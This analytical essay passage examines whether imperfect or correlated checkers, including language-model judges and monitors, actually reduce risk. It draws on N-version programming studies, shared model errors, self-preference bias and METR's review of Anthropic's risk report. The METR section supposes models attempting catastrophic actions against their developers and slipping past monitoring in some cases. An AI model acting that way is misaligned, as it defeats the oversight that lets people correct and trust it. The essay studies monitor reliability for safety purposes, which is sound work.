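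Most of the programs were very reliable, but two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as expected if their failures were independent. One shared fault arose because programmers who never spoke to one another took the same shortcut of comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can differ after rounding.

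Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson point out that they had tested only one aspect of the method, whether the versions' failures are statistically independent. Several versions may still be more reliable than one, but multiplying their failure rates overstates the benefit.

NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't show that programs fail independently at the very low failure rates life-critical software needs. If two programs each fail once in 10,000 runs and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in 100 million runs. To show with 95% confidence that joint failures are no more common than that, a tester would need about 300 million runs without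 a joint failure.

Language-model checkers that miss a large share of errors are easier to study, because a few hundred failing cases would show most of the overlap in what they miss. Rare catastrophes are still hard to study because there are almost no cases to test.

### Shared errors among language models

*Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are again experimenting with many versions of a program, now that language models have made each version easy to produce. But language models often learn from similar data, so there is little reason to expect their errors to be more independent than the students' were.

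*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on two collections of test results and found that pairs of models often chose the same wrong answer. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The companies have disclosed no direct relationship between the models, but agreement this close suggests a connection. A developer who buys a worker from one company and a checker from another may therefore find the two less independent than expected.

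The same study found that more accurate models shared more of their errors. Faulty answer keys could explain part of this, because good models would agree on the correct answer and all be marked wrong. If the rest of the overlap is real, better models will not automatically make better pairs, because the errors they still make will overlap more.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found an even stronger pattern on multiple-choice law questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Weaker models also lowered the vote's score, so the gap isn't due to shared errors alone.

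At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but with four options per question, 15 models guessing at random would include a right answer 98.7% of the time. The figure is therefore weak evidence for the paper's interpretation that the group collectively knew the answers.

Suppose a checker solves each question itself, is right 90% of the time, and approves the worker model's answer when the two answers match. If the two models erred independently, the checker would catch at least 90% of the worker's errors, and a developer might assume that it does. But if the checker also fails on 60% of the questions the worker gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 87% of those cases, it approves 0.60 × 0.87 = 52% of the worker's errors, even though its average accuracy is still 90%.

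Errors also overlap in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models' errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because every sensible forecaster errs in the same direction when something unlikely happens. The human figures also came from an earlier study, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But the correlation was just as high after the researchers removed questions whose answers the models might have seen in training.

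A checker may also overrate work that resembles its own. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which models favoured their own responses, and those better at recognising their own text favoured it more strongly. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favour models from the same family and unrelated models that behave similarly.

This bias is hard to measure because a model's own family may produce better answers. *Who Judges Matters* suggests tasks with checkable answers as one way to separate bias from quality. For a safety claim, it would be useful to compare the checker's false-accept rate on its own family's errors with its rate on similar errors by other models. If the checker approves its own family's errors more often, a rate measured on a mixture of models will understate the risk in a system built from one family.

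### False reassurance

The formula treats e as fixed, but people may work less carefully once they know that a check exists. Suppose human reviewers catch 60% of errors on their own. If 2% of tasks contain an error, 0.8% of tasks end in harm. A developer then adds a model that catches 50.6% of errors, and the reviewers start to skim and catch only 20% of what it lets through. The remaining risk is 0.02 × 0.494 × 0.80 = 0.79%, barely lower than before. If the model instead approved 60% of errors, the risk would rise to 0.96%, higher than with the reviewers alone.

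The numbers in this example are invented, but the behaviour is plausible. In *TeamBench*, people who acted as Verifier for two AI agents mostly gave quick approvals. The study didn't compare them with people who knew that no other check existed, so it can't show how much less careful the agents' presence made them.

An approval also leaves a record, which someone may later treat as evidence that the work was sound. If 2% of the work is wrong, an approval from a checker with Gemini 3 Flash's measured rates would lower the chance that a given piece is wrong only to 1.9%. A log of thousands of these approvals may still look like strong evidence.

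A developer can also misjudge from the log how often the first model errs. Suppose the model makes 200 errors in 10,000 tasks, and the checker rejects 101 of them and approves 99. A developer who believes that the checker catches 90% of errors will infer from the 101 rejections that there were about 112 errors and that 11 got through, when nearly nine times as many did. A weak checker therefore makes both e and m look smaller than they are, and the claim can be further from the truth than first calculated.

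Sometimes the check isn't running. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen conversations, to block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on those chats from May 2025, when the company first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. Contractors are a smaller group than the public, so the added risk may have been modest. But c was zero for those chats, and measuring the classifiers' accuracy would not have revealed that they weren't running.

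### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a safety argument that relies partly on checks. One section assesses the risk that models with access to important systems could act against their developers' intentions and cause a catastrophe. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that, for several kinds of misbehaviour, catastrophic harm is "likely to be mitigated". The mitigations include automated monitoring, reviews of code changes and classifiers that block actions. The Next Web noted that Anthropic rated this risk as low, up from very low in February.

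Part of the argument is that a model attempting harm would probably try more than once, so monitoring would catch at least one attempt. The chance of that depends on whether the monitor's misses are independent. If a monitor misses 49.4% of attempts independently, it has a 97% chance of catching at least one of five. If it catches either every attempt of that kind or none, the chance is only 50.6%. The 49.4% comes from the coding experiment and is used here as an illustration. Anthropic's monitors may be much better or worse.

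METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this section in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training, and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

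The reason for the agreement matters because capabilities grow. Suppose a model attempts something catastrophic in 1% of some set of situations, could carry it out 1% of the time, and gets past the safeguards between 5% and 50% of the time. The risk is then between 5 and 50 in a million. If a later model could succeed half the time and nothing else changed, the risk would be between 250 and 2,500 in a million. Uncertainty about the safeguards matters little in the first case, because the model's limited ability keeps both ends of the range low, but it would matter far more in the second.

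Jurkovic and colleagues call METR's review relatively lightweight. They worked solely from Anthropic's internal report, so they did not measure how often the monitors miss something. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and METR's conclusions did not change during the publication process. The review gives good reasons to doubt how much the safeguards contribute, but it does not provide a value for m.

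METR (2026) had reached a similar conclusion in May about another part of Anthropic's argument, on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model could automate research and development. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate. Among other faults, a staff survey had a small sample, and Anthropic had counted a missing response to one question as a "no".

METR agreed with that conclusion partly because the model had proved incapable of such work in key areas of METR's own evaluations. This check is more useful than another reading of the same report, since the evaluations could have contradicted it. Anthropic also had its own model, Claude, review the risk assessment, and included the review in its August report. Any specific faults Claude found would be worth checking, but its approval would add little, given the evidence on self-preference.

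### The case for counting imperfect checkers

An imperfect checker can still be worth having. In the first calculation, the weak checker cut the remaining risk from 2% to 0.99%. If a harmful result costs $10,000, that saves about $101 per task on average, far more than a typical model call costs. The developer's claim gets the size of the reduction wrong, but an accurate claim could still mention the checker.

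Some evidence also suggests that Verifiers help teams succeed. Heng reanalysed published *TeamBench* runs by six models on 28 tasks and found that removing the Verifier lowered the pass rate by 11 to 12 percentage points, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The original test with Gemini 3 Flash suggested the opposite, but it used partial scores and only one model.

Two problems weaken the newer result. The conditions differed in the amount of compute they used as well as in their roles, and the default grader requires a sign-off file that single agents often fail to write. When Heng counted runs that failed only because this file was missing as passes, the full team's lead over a fully informed single agent shrank from 19.5 points to 4.9 and was no longer statistically significant. A team without a Verifier also has no agent assigned to write the file, so this grading requirement may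 account for some of the Verifier's apparent value.

Even if the full gain of 11 or 12 points is real, it measures how many more tasks the team finishes, whereas a safety claim depends on how often the Verifier approves failed work. A Verifier could increase the number of finished tasks by sending back work that the Executor then repairs, and still approve many of the failures that remain.

Supporters of separate roles can also argue that visible roles leave records that an auditor can check. This is an advantage over a single model that checks its work silently. *TeamBench* could count false approvals only because each Verifier had recorded a verdict. An investigator can also see which evidence a reviewer cited and whether anyone acted on its objection.

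The records help only if someone examines them, which can take a lot of work. If 2% of submissions are wrong and the checker has the pooled *TeamBench* rates, about 1.1% of its approvals are wrong. An auditor would have to examine about 280 approvals to expect to find three mistakes. The record can also misrepresent which agent did the work, as when a planner trained with the rest of its system embeds an answer in a question.

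### The evidence a checking role needs

Anthropic has made a similar point about safety tests in general. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes the company's view that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Anthropic recommends comparing AI graders with human experts and reporting statistical uncertainty. For a claim that relies on a checking role, the evidence should include four measurements:

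- **The false-accept rate on relevant errors.** To support a 90% catch rate with 95% confidence, a developer needs at least 29 errors if the checker catches them all, or 61 if it misses two. At an error rate of 2%, finding 29 natural errors takes about 1,450 tasks. Planting errors is quicker, but planted errors may be easier to catch than the model's own.
- **A role ablation.** With information and computing budget matched, the outcome to count is how many harmful errors get released, because a higher average score can hide them.
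- **The overlap of errors.** If the claim relies on several checkers, the developer should report the share of errors that all of them approved. Individual miss rates can't supply this figure, and neither can the fact that the models come from different companies.
- **Proof that a rejection has an effect.** The developer can send work with known faults through the live system and count how much of it gets released. The test should include timeouts, missing verdicts and routes that bypass the checker.

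These measurements describe a particular combination of models, prompts and software. A developer who replaces the worker, retrains the system or changes the release process has to repeat any measurements the change could affect.

Without this evidence, a developer can still run the checker and leave it out of the risk estimate. In the example, that means setting m to 100% and reporting a risk of 2%. If 2% is too high for the intended use, the developer has to measure the checker, find a better one or reduce the first model's errors.
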